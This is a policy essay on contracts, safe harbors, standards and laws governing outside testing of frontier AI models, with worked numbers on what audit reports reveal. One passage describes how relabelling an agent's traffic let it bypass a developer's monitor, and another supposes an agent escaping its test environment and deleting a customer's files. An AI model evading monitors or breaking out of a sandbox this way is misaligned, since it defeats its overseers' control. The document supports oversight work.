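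Progress since then has been slow. CyberScoop reported in early 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tight control over outside security research. OpenAI chose the testers in its network and decided which of them to use, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy still defined good-faith research as testing for the sole purpose of finding a reportable vulnerability. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing, but its policy also barred them from revealing that a flaw existed without notice from the company. IBM's safe harbor, dated February 2025, covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" (IBM, 2025), so it has the same gap as the Justice Department's policy.

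### OpenAI's policy as an example

The wording of such a policy determines how much a tester gives up for protection. A good example is the April 2023 version of OpenAI's vulnerability disclosure policy, from before the company added model safety research.

The policy authorizes outsiders to test only OpenAI's websites, programming interface and cloud storage. It prohibits overloading the service, deceiving employees and using stolen passwords. A tester who comes across model weights or source code must stop, delete them and send a report immediately.

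OpenAI treats the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws, agrees not to bring claims under section 1201 of the DMCA for bypassing its technical controls, and waives any terms of service that would interfere with security research. It also promises not to start or support legal action over accidental, good-faith breaches of the policy. These promises are close to those that Longpre and colleagues later proposed. But the policy contains no promise about accounts, so OpenAI could presumably ban a tester without violating it.

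In return, OpenAI asks for a lot of secrecy. The tester must send an encrypted report to OpenAI's designated email address within 24 hours of finding a flaw and discuss the flaw only through that address. She must keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorizes their release. OpenAI "aims" to give that authorization within 90 days, but the policy doesn't allow her to publish without it, even if OpenAI misses that target.

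This is an approval right, similar to those in contracts with invited auditors. Under the 2024 proposal, by contrast, the tester may disclose the findings after an agreed period, whether or not the company is ready.

OpenAI also withdraws protection from anyone who reports a flaw "under threat of full disclosure". This sensibly excludes blackmail, but a nervous tester might read it as also forbidding publication deadlines. Security researchers routinely tell a company that they will publish after 90 days whether or not it has fixed the flaw, because a deadline gives the company a reason to fix it. OpenAI could add a sentence saying that announcing a reasonable publication date is not a threat.

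Secrecy periods, like delays to an invited auditor's report, make sense only for flaws an attacker could use. A developer that extends its security policy to cover model behavior should therefore shorten or drop the period for other flaws, such as a model's tendency to flatter users who mention their politics.

### Flaws that affect several developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. In his 2024 talk, Longpre pointed out that a tester who finds one may not know whom to tell. She might have to find individual employees' email addresses at each company, and she might never learn which other products rely on the flawed models. Some academics rush to post their results before a rival does.

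*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with common rules for testers, so that a company can reproduce a flaw quickly. It also recommends that developers run reporting programs that cover many kinds of flaws and include legal safe harbors. It calls for shared infrastructure to send each report to every company the flaw may affect.

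The shared system could warn several developers about the same flaw. An invited auditor usually can't, because confidentiality terms stop it from telling one developer about a weakness it found at another. An uninvited tester has no such duty unless she has accepted one, but a policy like OpenAI's allows her to discuss the flaw only with OpenAI. With an exception to that rule, she could still warn other affected developers in confidence.

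### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any company using its platform can adopt, on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It extends HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research to cover tests of how an AI system behaves, including attempts to bypass its safeguards and research into unintended outputs. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorized work.

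HackerOne's standard is meant to fix several weaknesses in companies' own policies. Under it, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the company and the tester disagree, they should look to established practice. The company can't withdraw protection retroactively, and protection shouldn't depend on whether the tester accepted particular terms when she sent her report. A standard text also saves testers from interpreting a different policy at each company.

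HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting it doesn't change which systems a company has opened to testing, so an AI developer could display HackerOne's badge while listing only its website and leaving out its best model. The commitments HackerOne describes also cover legal action but not account suspension, so a tester would still need a separate promise to protect her access.

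### Objections to safe harbors

Developers worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. In a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the proposal's authors argue that testers get protection only if they obey the law and the reporting rules, and that they may have to prove in court afterwards that they did. Someone who uses a chatbot to write malware and attacks a hospital with it has broken those rules and cannot expect protection from a legal safe harbor.

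This reply is convincing for the legal half of the proposal, because a promise not to sue doesn't make the model more likely to answer a dangerous request. It is less convincing for the technical half, because keeping a suspicious account open gives its owner more chances to get dangerous information, which a later lawsuit can't take back. Registration and traceable keys reduce this risk, and a developer could require closer checks for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. Longpre and colleagues themselves wrote that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

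Good faith can also be hard to judge. Suppose a tester works for a company that sells filters for chatbots. She finds a real flaw, reports it, waits 90 days and publishes an article that recommends her employer's product. She wants to make money, but she has followed every rule and the public still benefits. A policy based on motive might not protect her. One based on conduct (what she tested, whether she harmed anyone, when she published) would, and conduct is easier for an outsider to check.

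Somebody still has to decide whether research was done in good faith when the case is close. If the developer decides, it can call any embarrassing research bad faith. HackerOne's framework relies on established practice, which is better, but AI research has fewer settled customs than computer security, and the framework names no arbitrator. A small panel of researchers and lawyers could settle most disputes faster than a court.

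The most serious objection to a safe harbor is that it binds only the company that offers it. Many businesses build their products on another company's model. If a tester jailbreaks a bank's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI's promise doesn't stop the bank from suing. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, partly addresses this in its own safe harbor. It shares the substance of a report with an affected third party only after telling the researcher and getting the third party's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with her written permission.

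A company can't waive criminal law. Longpre and colleagues note that asking a model for certain images can be illegal even when the purpose is to test it, so they want governments to set clear rules for such tests. A company's published authorization does help indirectly with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, since a prosecutor would find it hard to prove unauthorized access to a system whose owner had invited the public to test it. The authorization would help less if the tester went beyond what it allowed.

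A developer can also change its policy at any time. A ban on retroactive changes protects tests already done, but a year-long project could lose protection halfway through. The developer could promise several months' notice of any change. A law would give testers firmer protection. The EU's code of practice for AI models has its own protection for external evaluators, but most testers elsewhere depend on the developer's promises.

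### Indemnity for invited auditors

No safe harbor gives a tester access to the weights of a closed model, an unreleased version or the company's records. The student who compares Zulu with English can show that the chatbot is less safe in one language, but she would need an invitation from the developer to find out whether it knew about this before release.

An invited auditor faces less risk under the CFAA because its contract authorizes the work, but its deeper access exposes it to larger claims. Suppose the auditor is testing an AI agent on the developer's systems. The agent escapes from the test environment and deletes a customer's files, and the customer sues the auditor for $2 million. The developer's promise not to sue doesn't protect the auditor, because it doesn't bind the customer. Even if the auditor wins, it might spend $400,000 on lawyers.

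The auditor needs an *indemnity*, a promise by the developer to cover the auditor's losses from certain claims. The summary of the 2024 proposal uses the word "indemnifying" for its safe harbor, but the paper's model promise doesn't commit the developer to pay anyone. An uninvited tester can hardly expect an indemnity, because the developer would be covering a stranger for tests it hadn't seen. An invited auditor can reasonably ask for one, because the developer knows who the auditor is and has agreed to the work.

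A useful indemnity would cover claims by anyone outside the contract, including customers and other companies. It would pay legal costs as they arise, because an auditor with little money could go bankrupt waiting for reimbursement at the end of a case. It should also continue after the contract ends, since people may sue years later.

The developer can fairly exclude losses that the auditor causes deliberately, through gross negligence, or by working outside the agreed scope. But if the developer could refuse to pay over any breach, however small, it could search for one after an unfavorable report. The contract should therefore limit the exclusion to breaches that caused the loss.

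A company that pays for an auditor's legal defence usually wants to run it and decide when to settle, which can affect what the auditor is able to publish. Suppose the customer offers to drop its claim if the auditor withdraws the part of its report about the escaped agent. The developer might gladly accept, since settling would save it $2 million and remove an embarrassing finding. The contract should therefore require the auditor's consent to any settlement that restricts what it can publish or requires it to admit fault.

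Standard business contracts often require suppliers to cover their customers' losses. AI companies' public terms also protect the company. Anthropic's, for example, disclaim all warranties about the accuracy, security and reliability of its products, CyberScoop reported. A developer that starts from a standard supplier contract may ask a small nonprofit auditor to pay, without limit, for any harm connected with the audit.

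A fairer contract would cap the auditor's liability, perhaps at the amount its insurance covers. The developer might reasonably want a higher cap for leaks of confidential information, because the auditor controls its own security. But the contract should state that publishing a finding the auditor was entitled to publish never counts as a leak, however much the finding costs the developer. Otherwise, a developer that had given up its right to approve publication could still deter the auditor from publishing by threatening to sue for damages.

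## Laws and standards that set the terms

A small auditor can ask a developer to drop an approval right or an unlimited liability clause, but it usually needs access more than the developer needs the report. Outside rules can settle some of these terms before negotiations begin. Several existed by late 2026, though companies and auditors had adopted most of them voluntarily.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it fixes | Who enforces it | What it leaves open |
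|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, a standard written by auditors | Auditors that adopt it | The developer may not control the auditor, and the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest | No regulator; readers can check the auditor's answers | Control by a competitor, recent jobs, job offers |
| Safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice | Developers that signed it | Outside testing, access after release, no retaliation | The European Commission, through the AI Act | Who picks the auditor, how much access is "adequate" |
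| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies | An outside auditor, and a board committee that receives its reports | Nobody | Access, methods, publication |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Disclosure of outside evaluators' role, and explanations for redactions | The state attorney general | Whether an audit takes place at all |

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, wrote the AEF-1 standard to set minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to the standard, which covers auditors' independence, access and transparency. An auditor that follows it fills in a checklist about the conditions it worked under.

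AEF-1 has two main rules on independence. Section 2.2 sets a minimum term that the developer must not exercise organizational or financial control over the auditor, so a developer's subsidiary can't qualify even if it discloses its ownership. Section 2.4 requires only that the auditor disclose conflicts of interest. An auditor that owns shares in the developer can therefore meet section 2.4 by disclosing them, so readers of a report that follows AEF-1 still have to check the disclosures for conflicts.

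Disclosure also depends on good questions, and a critic has found gaps in AEF-1's checklist. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who left the developer last month, or is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was "No". METR's *Frontier Risk Report* credits a contributor who had recently worked at OpenAI, one of the companies it covered, but its checklist doesn't show this.

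The first case is less damning than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is METR's own disclosures section. METR disclosed the talks even though the checklist didn't cover them, but a less open auditor could have answered every question correctly without mentioning them. The journal *PNAS* avoids this problem by asking authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could include the same question and another about current job talks.

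Section 2.2 has another gap because it mentions only control by the developer being audited. OpenAI could control an auditor of Anthropic without violating it, although the auditor would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panelist with ties to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

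Bak-Coleman adds that none of the checklist's specific questions would cover an auditor whose sister owns shares in the developer, or whose main donor has invested in it. Section 2.4's general wording seems broad enough to cover both, since it refers to any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, but an auditor that relied on the checklist alone could miss them. Neither the standard nor any amount of disclosure can remove an auditor's hope that the developer will invite it back.

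METR applied AEF-1 to the *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce has promised to use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. This already helps readers, because reports that cover the same questions are much easier to compare than reports that each describe their terms in their own way.

### Stricter terms for embedded auditors

In September 2026, after several AI executives had called for embedded auditors, the Forum published an open letter with tougher conditions. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for the following terms:

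- Developers should not own or govern the auditor, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- The auditor should have full editorial control and be able to speak promptly to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
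- The developer should not retaliate over unflattering findings, for instance by suing, and the auditor's funding should survive them.
- The auditor should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including one-on-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions should protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The term about disagreement is unusual and worth copying. A developer's safety researchers may think an auditor has exaggerated or missed a danger, and readers would learn more from both opinions than from a compromise that neither side fully believes.

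None of the embedded agreements announced over the next two months met all these conditions. Anthropic's agreement with METR came closest, but it bars access to the architecture of Anthropic's models, which is the company's own secret rather than a customer's. OpenAI's agreements fell further short of the conditions on access. The letter is not binding, and its signatories wrote that developers and governments would need to standardize, codify and enforce such conditions.

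On October 14, METR asked AI developers for private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reported. METR presented the proposal as a way to keep the public better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

Private interviews would help most when employees are afraid to speak up. An engineer is more likely to mention a gap in monitoring if no manager is listening. But the contract would also have to protect her afterwards, since a request for an attestation could reveal who talked. An auditor could reduce this risk by interviewing many employees, including some who have nothing to do with the subject.

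A requirement to publish promptly needs a specific deadline to be enforceable, such as "within 30 days of the final draft," because the parties could argue for months over what "timely" means. Openness about redactions burdens a developer the least, and Anthropic accepted a version of it the day after METR made its proposal.

METR can't impose these terms. It could refuse to work without them, but it hasn't. A month later it agreed to study one of OpenAI's training runs, and the published terms listed no staff interviews. That was probably sensible, since METR will learn a good deal from the training records. It also suggests that even the best-known auditor can't insist on its own standard while other auditors will accept less.

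### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more detailed rules on outside testing. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that pose *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones. The main risks it covers are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires every developer of such a model to assess and reduce the model's risks, so a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

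Before releasing a model, a company that signed must have qualified independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The first of two exceptions applies if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that the company understands well. A small update to a chatbot could qualify. A model that was much better at biology might qualify for manipulation risk but could not for biological risk.

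The second exception applies if the company looks early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while auditors are scarce, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no careful auditor would sign. The Commission could guard against this by asking to see the contract the company offered as well as the public call.

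Under the code, the developer picks the evaluators, who must have the right expertise, good security and a commitment to protect confidential information. They must also be free of the developer's control and financially independent of it. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, but the code doesn't specify exactly when an evaluator needs a model's weights or needs to train the model further. A developer and an auditor could therefore disagree about whether black-box access was adequate.

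The rules for the period after release are more specific. Companies must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

1. the most capable version of the model on the market
2. that model's written reasoning, if it produces any
3. the version with the fewest safety measures, such as one trained to answer every request

The first exception, for models similar to an earlier safe one, applies here too. Companies must publish their criteria for judging access applications, and they may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission. The training ban addresses Casper and colleagues' concern that developers would teach their models to pass known tests.

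#### The promise not to retaliate

Companies that signed also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, which amounts to both a legal and a technical safe harbor. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published procedure for reporting flaws.

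That procedure can't let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself make a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's 2023 policy on reporting flaws had no firm limit. The code also states that disclosure on a timetable agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat, which OpenAI's policy left unclear.

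Suppose an evaluator finds on March 2 that a released model helps users manipulate elderly people into giving away money, and she tells the developer the same day. If the developer has neither fixed the flaw nor shown that publication would be unusually dangerous after thirty business days, or by about mid-April, she can publish, and the developer can't close her account for doing so.

The promise appears in the rules on monitoring after release, so an auditor who tests a model before release can't clearly rely on it and should put similar terms in the contract. It also may not cover an artist who tests an image generator from home, since the artist may not count as an independent external evaluator. Nor does it stop a developer from choosing a different auditor next time.

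#### What reaches the Commission and the public

Each developer must send the Commission a report on its model that includes any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. If nobody outside the company tested the model, the developer must explain why an exception applied. The evaluators still decide whether to publish their own findings. The public may see only a summary of the developer's report, so much of the benefit depends on whether the Commission's staff read the full version critically.

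The AI Act itself goes further by allowing the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and to demand the access those experts need, including to source code. The experts wouldn't need the developer's invitation or have to worry about being invited back. Their usefulness would still depend on the Commission choosing them well and telling the public what they find.

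### The White House Accord

In the United States, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

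The accord has four layers. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems function as intended. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

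Under the fourth layer, auditors report to someone above the managers whose work they examine. Auditors otherwise have to negotiate this term, and Transluce had to write something similar into its agreement with OpenAI. The third layer also directs auditors to the company's safeguards, which Zvi Mowshowitz found were not a main subject of OpenAI's November projects.

The accord leaves almost everything else open. It doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four layers includes publication. A company could hire a consulting firm, give it two weeks and a selection of documents, send the firm's report to three directors, tell the public nothing, and still fairly claim to have kept its promise.

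Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name any members or explain how it would work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the day's messages to the companies as "police yourselves". The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and governments could later write the measures into law.

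The accord may already have weakened an earlier promise. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thought this was plausibly true, but noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Sam Altman's pledge, made 17 days before the signing, to give auditors employee-like access. A company can meet an undemanding common standard more easily than a stricter one it set for itself. By contrast, when Anthropic announced METR's access in October, it cited both the accord and its own earlier commitment.

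### California's disclosure rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fixes fewer terms than the EU's code but has the force of law. It applies to large developers whose business brings them under the state's jurisdiction, wherever they are headquartered. A large developer must publish a general framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. It must also summarise outside evaluators' part in testing a new model.

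A developer can meet both duties by writing that it used no outside evaluators. SB 53 doesn't require an audit. An earlier version would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A previous California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

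Disclosure alone still puts some pressure on a company, because journalists can compare developers' answers. The pressure would be greater if the law required more detail. A developer could write "Outside experts evaluated the model for catastrophic risks" whether the experts had access to the model's weights for a month or used a chatbot for an afternoon. A better rule would require developers to disclose the auditor's name, the dates, the kind of access and whether the developer could block publication.

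SB 53 lets a developer redact its required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. Auditors have had to bargain for a similar right to explain cuts in their own reports. SB 53's duty to explain redactions covers only the developer's documents, so it wouldn't have helped METR and Redwood Research when OpenAI stopped them from disclosing redactions in the summer of 2026.

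The five-year rule may prove just as useful, because it creates an archive somewhat like the trial protocols that ethics committees kept. The developer holds the archive, so the public can't search it, but an investigator could later check whether text redacted as a trade secret really was one.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a large developer. If such a company made a false statement about an audit, the damage to its reputation would probably hurt it more than the fines. The law's whistleblower provisions are separate and don't cover an auditor's staff.

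### Testing by governments

Governments also test models, under agreements that the public mostly can't read. The US Commerce Department signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Government testers have some advantages over a nonprofit. They can use classified knowledge to judge whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon would work, which a private auditor often can't lawfully do. On the most secret subjects, government testers may well be the only outsiders who can test a model properly. They also don't need the developer's money, and the developer has good reasons not to offend them.

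Readers learn less from government testing than from private audits. A private auditor who agrees to secrecy can still push for the right to disclose the limits it worked under, while a government agency may prefer to say nothing, as OpenAI says the American and British testing bodies sometimes do. Government agencies can publish their findings, as the two countries' institutes did in late 2024 with joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

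The Trump administration has kept its rules for testing advanced AI models secret. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary government reviews of these models by August 1, and they finished on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. But Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House would share the details only with selected companies. In early November the administration was still refusing to release the details, according to The Information.

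Some of what the framework covers, such as particular tests for weapons knowledge, should stay secret, but the public could safely know the basic terms, including how long the government has to test a model, whether it can examine the weights and who receives the results. Semafor noted that a company left out of the August briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to join a program whose rules it hadn't seen.

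*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators maximize transparency by default and publish enough for others to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, to repeat it. The recommendation doesn't bind developers, so an auditor who wants to follow it still needs a contract that grants the necessary publication rights.

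### Should every audit have the same terms?

Developers have a reasonable case for negotiating each audit separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest developers, takes this view. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessments that are "fit-for-purpose" and take place "where appropriate". For example, Transluce needs test transcripts to judge OpenAI's tests, while an expert on viruses may need only the model and a laboratory. A law that gave both the same access would either expose secrets needlessly or give one of them too little to work with.

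This case is stronger because the science of evaluation is still immature. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, believes that evaluations can't yet certify a model as safe. It has also published a discussion that leaves open how flexible a template for evaluators' reports should be, since evaluations vary so widely. If a legislature wrote one method into law now, developers might spend years passing a test that researchers no longer trusted.

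Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the science is young but draws a different lesson. She thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced uniformly and across borders, to keep the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. Nobody can write good standards yet, because outsiders and rival companies don't know enough about what each developer does and how well it works. So she wants auditors to first publish as much of their evidence as possible.

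She says public evidence would help in three ways. Competitors could copy safety measures that worked, which they can rarely discuss privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed, could join the debate about standards. And everyone could judge the auditors, since a lenient investigation is easier to spot when its methods are published. METR's report on the Hugging Face hack included an appendix on its methods, but not METR's code or the instructions it gave its AI agents.

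This argument supports uniform publication terms now, even though it counts against uniform tests. A developer shouldn't be able to delete a result, even if researchers haven't settled on a way to measure deception. Deadlines for comments, explanations of redactions, protection from retaliation and a ban on payments that depend on the findings don't require settled measures either. Access, scope and duration depend on the research question, so the two sides should negotiate those terms and publish what they agreed.

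Uniform terms would also help the auditors with the least bargaining power. METR got Anthropic to give up its veto over publication, but SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If a law or a common standard ruled out vetoes, SecureBio wouldn't have to earn the same freedom through a trial period. Uniform terms would help developers that accept blunt public reports too, because they wouldn't look worse than rivals that suppressed theirs.

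The best objection to strict publication terms is that a developer can refuse a voluntary audit. METR allowed a silent exit in its *Frontier Risk Report* because of this problem, and a strict standard could have left it with two companies instead of four. Strict publication terms therefore work best where the law also requires the audit. The EU's code comes closest to combining the two, but a company can decline to sign it. The code also gives evaluators clearer rights after a model's release than before, when their findings could still change the decision to release it.

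## What a reader can infer from an audit the developer hosted

Most people who read an audit report never see the contract behind it, but the contract affects how much a favorable report should reassure them. The calculations below illustrate how much each contract term can matter. They use invented numbers because nobody knows how often frontier models have serious flaws or how often auditors find them.

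### What a clean report is worth

Suppose developers release 1,000 models and 200 of them (20%) have a serious flaw. An auditor examines every model, finds 70% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. It writes 140 adverse reports and 860 clean ones, including 60 for models whose flaws it missed. If every report is published unaltered, a model with a clean report has a 7.0% chance of a serious flaw (60 in 860).

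Suppose developers can get half of the adverse reports changed to read as clean, for instance by having the auditor remove the alarming conclusion. Readers then see 930 clean reports, 130 of them about flawed models. The chance that a model with a clean report is flawed doubles to 14.0%, although the auditor did the same work.

An auditor that hopes to be invited back can do similar damage even if nobody edits its report. If it doesn't look very hard, it might find only 40% of the flaws.

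| Terms | Clean reports | Flawed models among them | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report appears unaltered | 860 | 60 | 7.0% |
| Half of adverse reports are made to read as clean | 930 | 130 | 14.0% |
| A compliant auditor finds 40% of flaws | 920 | 120 | 13.0% |
| Both problems at once | 960 | 160 | 16.7% |

All four rows follow from one formula. If *p* is the chance of a flaw before the audit and *d* is the share of flaws that readers eventually hear about, then:

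> chance of a flaw after a clean report = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Editing half of the adverse reports cuts *d* from 70% to 35%, which is slightly worse than hiring the compliant auditor. If developers could edit every adverse report, *d* would be zero and a clean report would leave the chance unchanged at 20%.

Readers can't tell from a clean report whether the auditor was too timid or the developer edited the findings, and the two problems need different remedies. Giving the auditor editorial control prevents such edits but doesn't make a timid auditor look harder. Independent selection might, but the developer could still edit the report. In the Gujarat trial, changing how auditors were selected and paid, together with repeat checks, cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

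Access also affects how many flaws an auditor finds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR found during its three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. One of Anthropic's monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic, which then bypassed the monitor. An auditor with only black-box access would almost certainly have missed this, so its clean report would have been very weak evidence that Anthropic's monitoring worked, even with full freedom to publish.

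An adverse draft can also become a clean report because the developer fixed the flaw. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. If the 70 altered reports in the example had changed because the models improved, only 60 of the 930 clean reports (6.5%) would cover flawed models. The published text might be identical whether the developer changed the model or only the report, so readers need to know which happened.

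The right to disclose limits can undo most of the damage from editing if auditors may say whether a cut affected their conclusions. Suppose that a tenth of the 860 genuinely clean reports contain a harmless redaction, and that auditors may write only "this report contains redactions". That notice would appear on 156 clean-looking reports, and 76 of those models (49%) would have a flaw. The notice would alarm readers and be unfair to the developers of the other 80. If auditors could also say whether the cuts affected their conclusions, readers could tell the 70 altered reports from the 86 with harmless redactions. A model with an unmarked clean report would again have a 7.0% chance of a flaw.

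### What silence reveals

A developer with an approval right might block every adverse report without editing any report's text. In the first example, it would block the 140 adverse reports and allow the 860 clean ones. A clean report would still leave a 7.0% chance of a flaw, because the developer would not have changed any adverse report into a clean one.

If readers know that every model had an audit, a developer gains little by blocking publication of an adverse report. Developers block only adverse reports, so readers can infer from a missing report that the auditor found a flaw.

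Auditors make mistakes, so a missing report is slightly weaker evidence of a flaw. If the auditor wrongly reported flaws in 5% of the sound models, developers would block another 40 reports, and the chance that a model with a missing report was flawed would be 78%. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a mistaken adverse finding can bring a company unjustified negative attention. Even a developer with a sound model might therefore block a report.

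The absence of a published report is much harder to interpret when readers don't know whether an audit took place. Suppose only half of the developers commission an audit, whether or not their models have flaws, and nobody else knows which half. The audits produce 70 adverse reports, which the developers block. Readers then see no report on those 70 models or on the 500 that had no audit. Of these 570 models, 170 have a flaw, so a model without a published report has a 29.8% chance of being flawed. That is higher than the 20% rate among all models, but readers can't tell a developer that blocked an adverse report from one that never hired an auditor.

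This helps the developer less as audits become more common. If nine in ten developers commissioned one, readers could infer a 65% chance of a flaw from a developer's silence, even if every individual audit were kept secret. If only one in ten did, the chance would be 21%, and readers would learn almost nothing from silence.

Readers cannot draw reliable conclusions from the absence of a report if the developer can block publication, or from a published report if the developer controls its content. A contract that removes only one of these powers leaves the other problem in place.

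Blocking can also make clean reports less reliable if the developer can quietly hire another auditor. Suppose each developer secretly hires two auditors, each of which independently finds 70% of flaws, and publishes a clean report if it gets at least one. Both auditors would find the flaw in 98 of the 200 flawed models, but the other 102 would get at least one clean report. A model with a published clean report would then have an 11.3% chance of being flawed, even though both auditors were honest and nobody altered their reports. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes the same problem with credit ratings, where shopping around can bias the published ratings even if every agency's estimates are unbiased.

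### When companies disclose bad news voluntarily

Economists have long studied what people should infer from a seller's silence, and their best-known result is optimistic. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie, but may be vague. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. Since the seller gains nothing by being vague, the seller discloses the true number.

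Dranove and Jin describe a process economists call *unraveling*. The best seller discloses first to stand out from the rest, the second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst seller is silent. If AI audits worked this way, developers would publish their reports without any law or contract requiring it, because readers would assume the worst about anyone who didn't.

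The result depends on strong assumptions. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) derives it for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them, and assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something, which someone reading about an AI model usually can't do.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. The salesman then presents the most favorable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes only that the rest are no better than the worst fact presented. A developer's summary of an audit can work similarly. If it gives scores of 97, 95 and 92 for three tests out of ten, a careful reader can conclude that the other seven scores were 92 or lower, but can't tell whether they were all 91 or one of them was 12.

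Dranove and Jin list other ways unraveling can fail. Disclosure may be costly, for example, and an audit report can expose trade secrets. Buyers may not pay attention or may not understand what they read. Restaurants usually kept their hygiene reports to themselves until regulators made them publish.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines a problem in company finance that resembles the secret audits in the earlier example. Managers often withhold information even when publishing it would not help a competitor. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), the key to models of this problem is that nobody can verify that a person knows nothing. A manager with bad news can therefore pretend to have no news.

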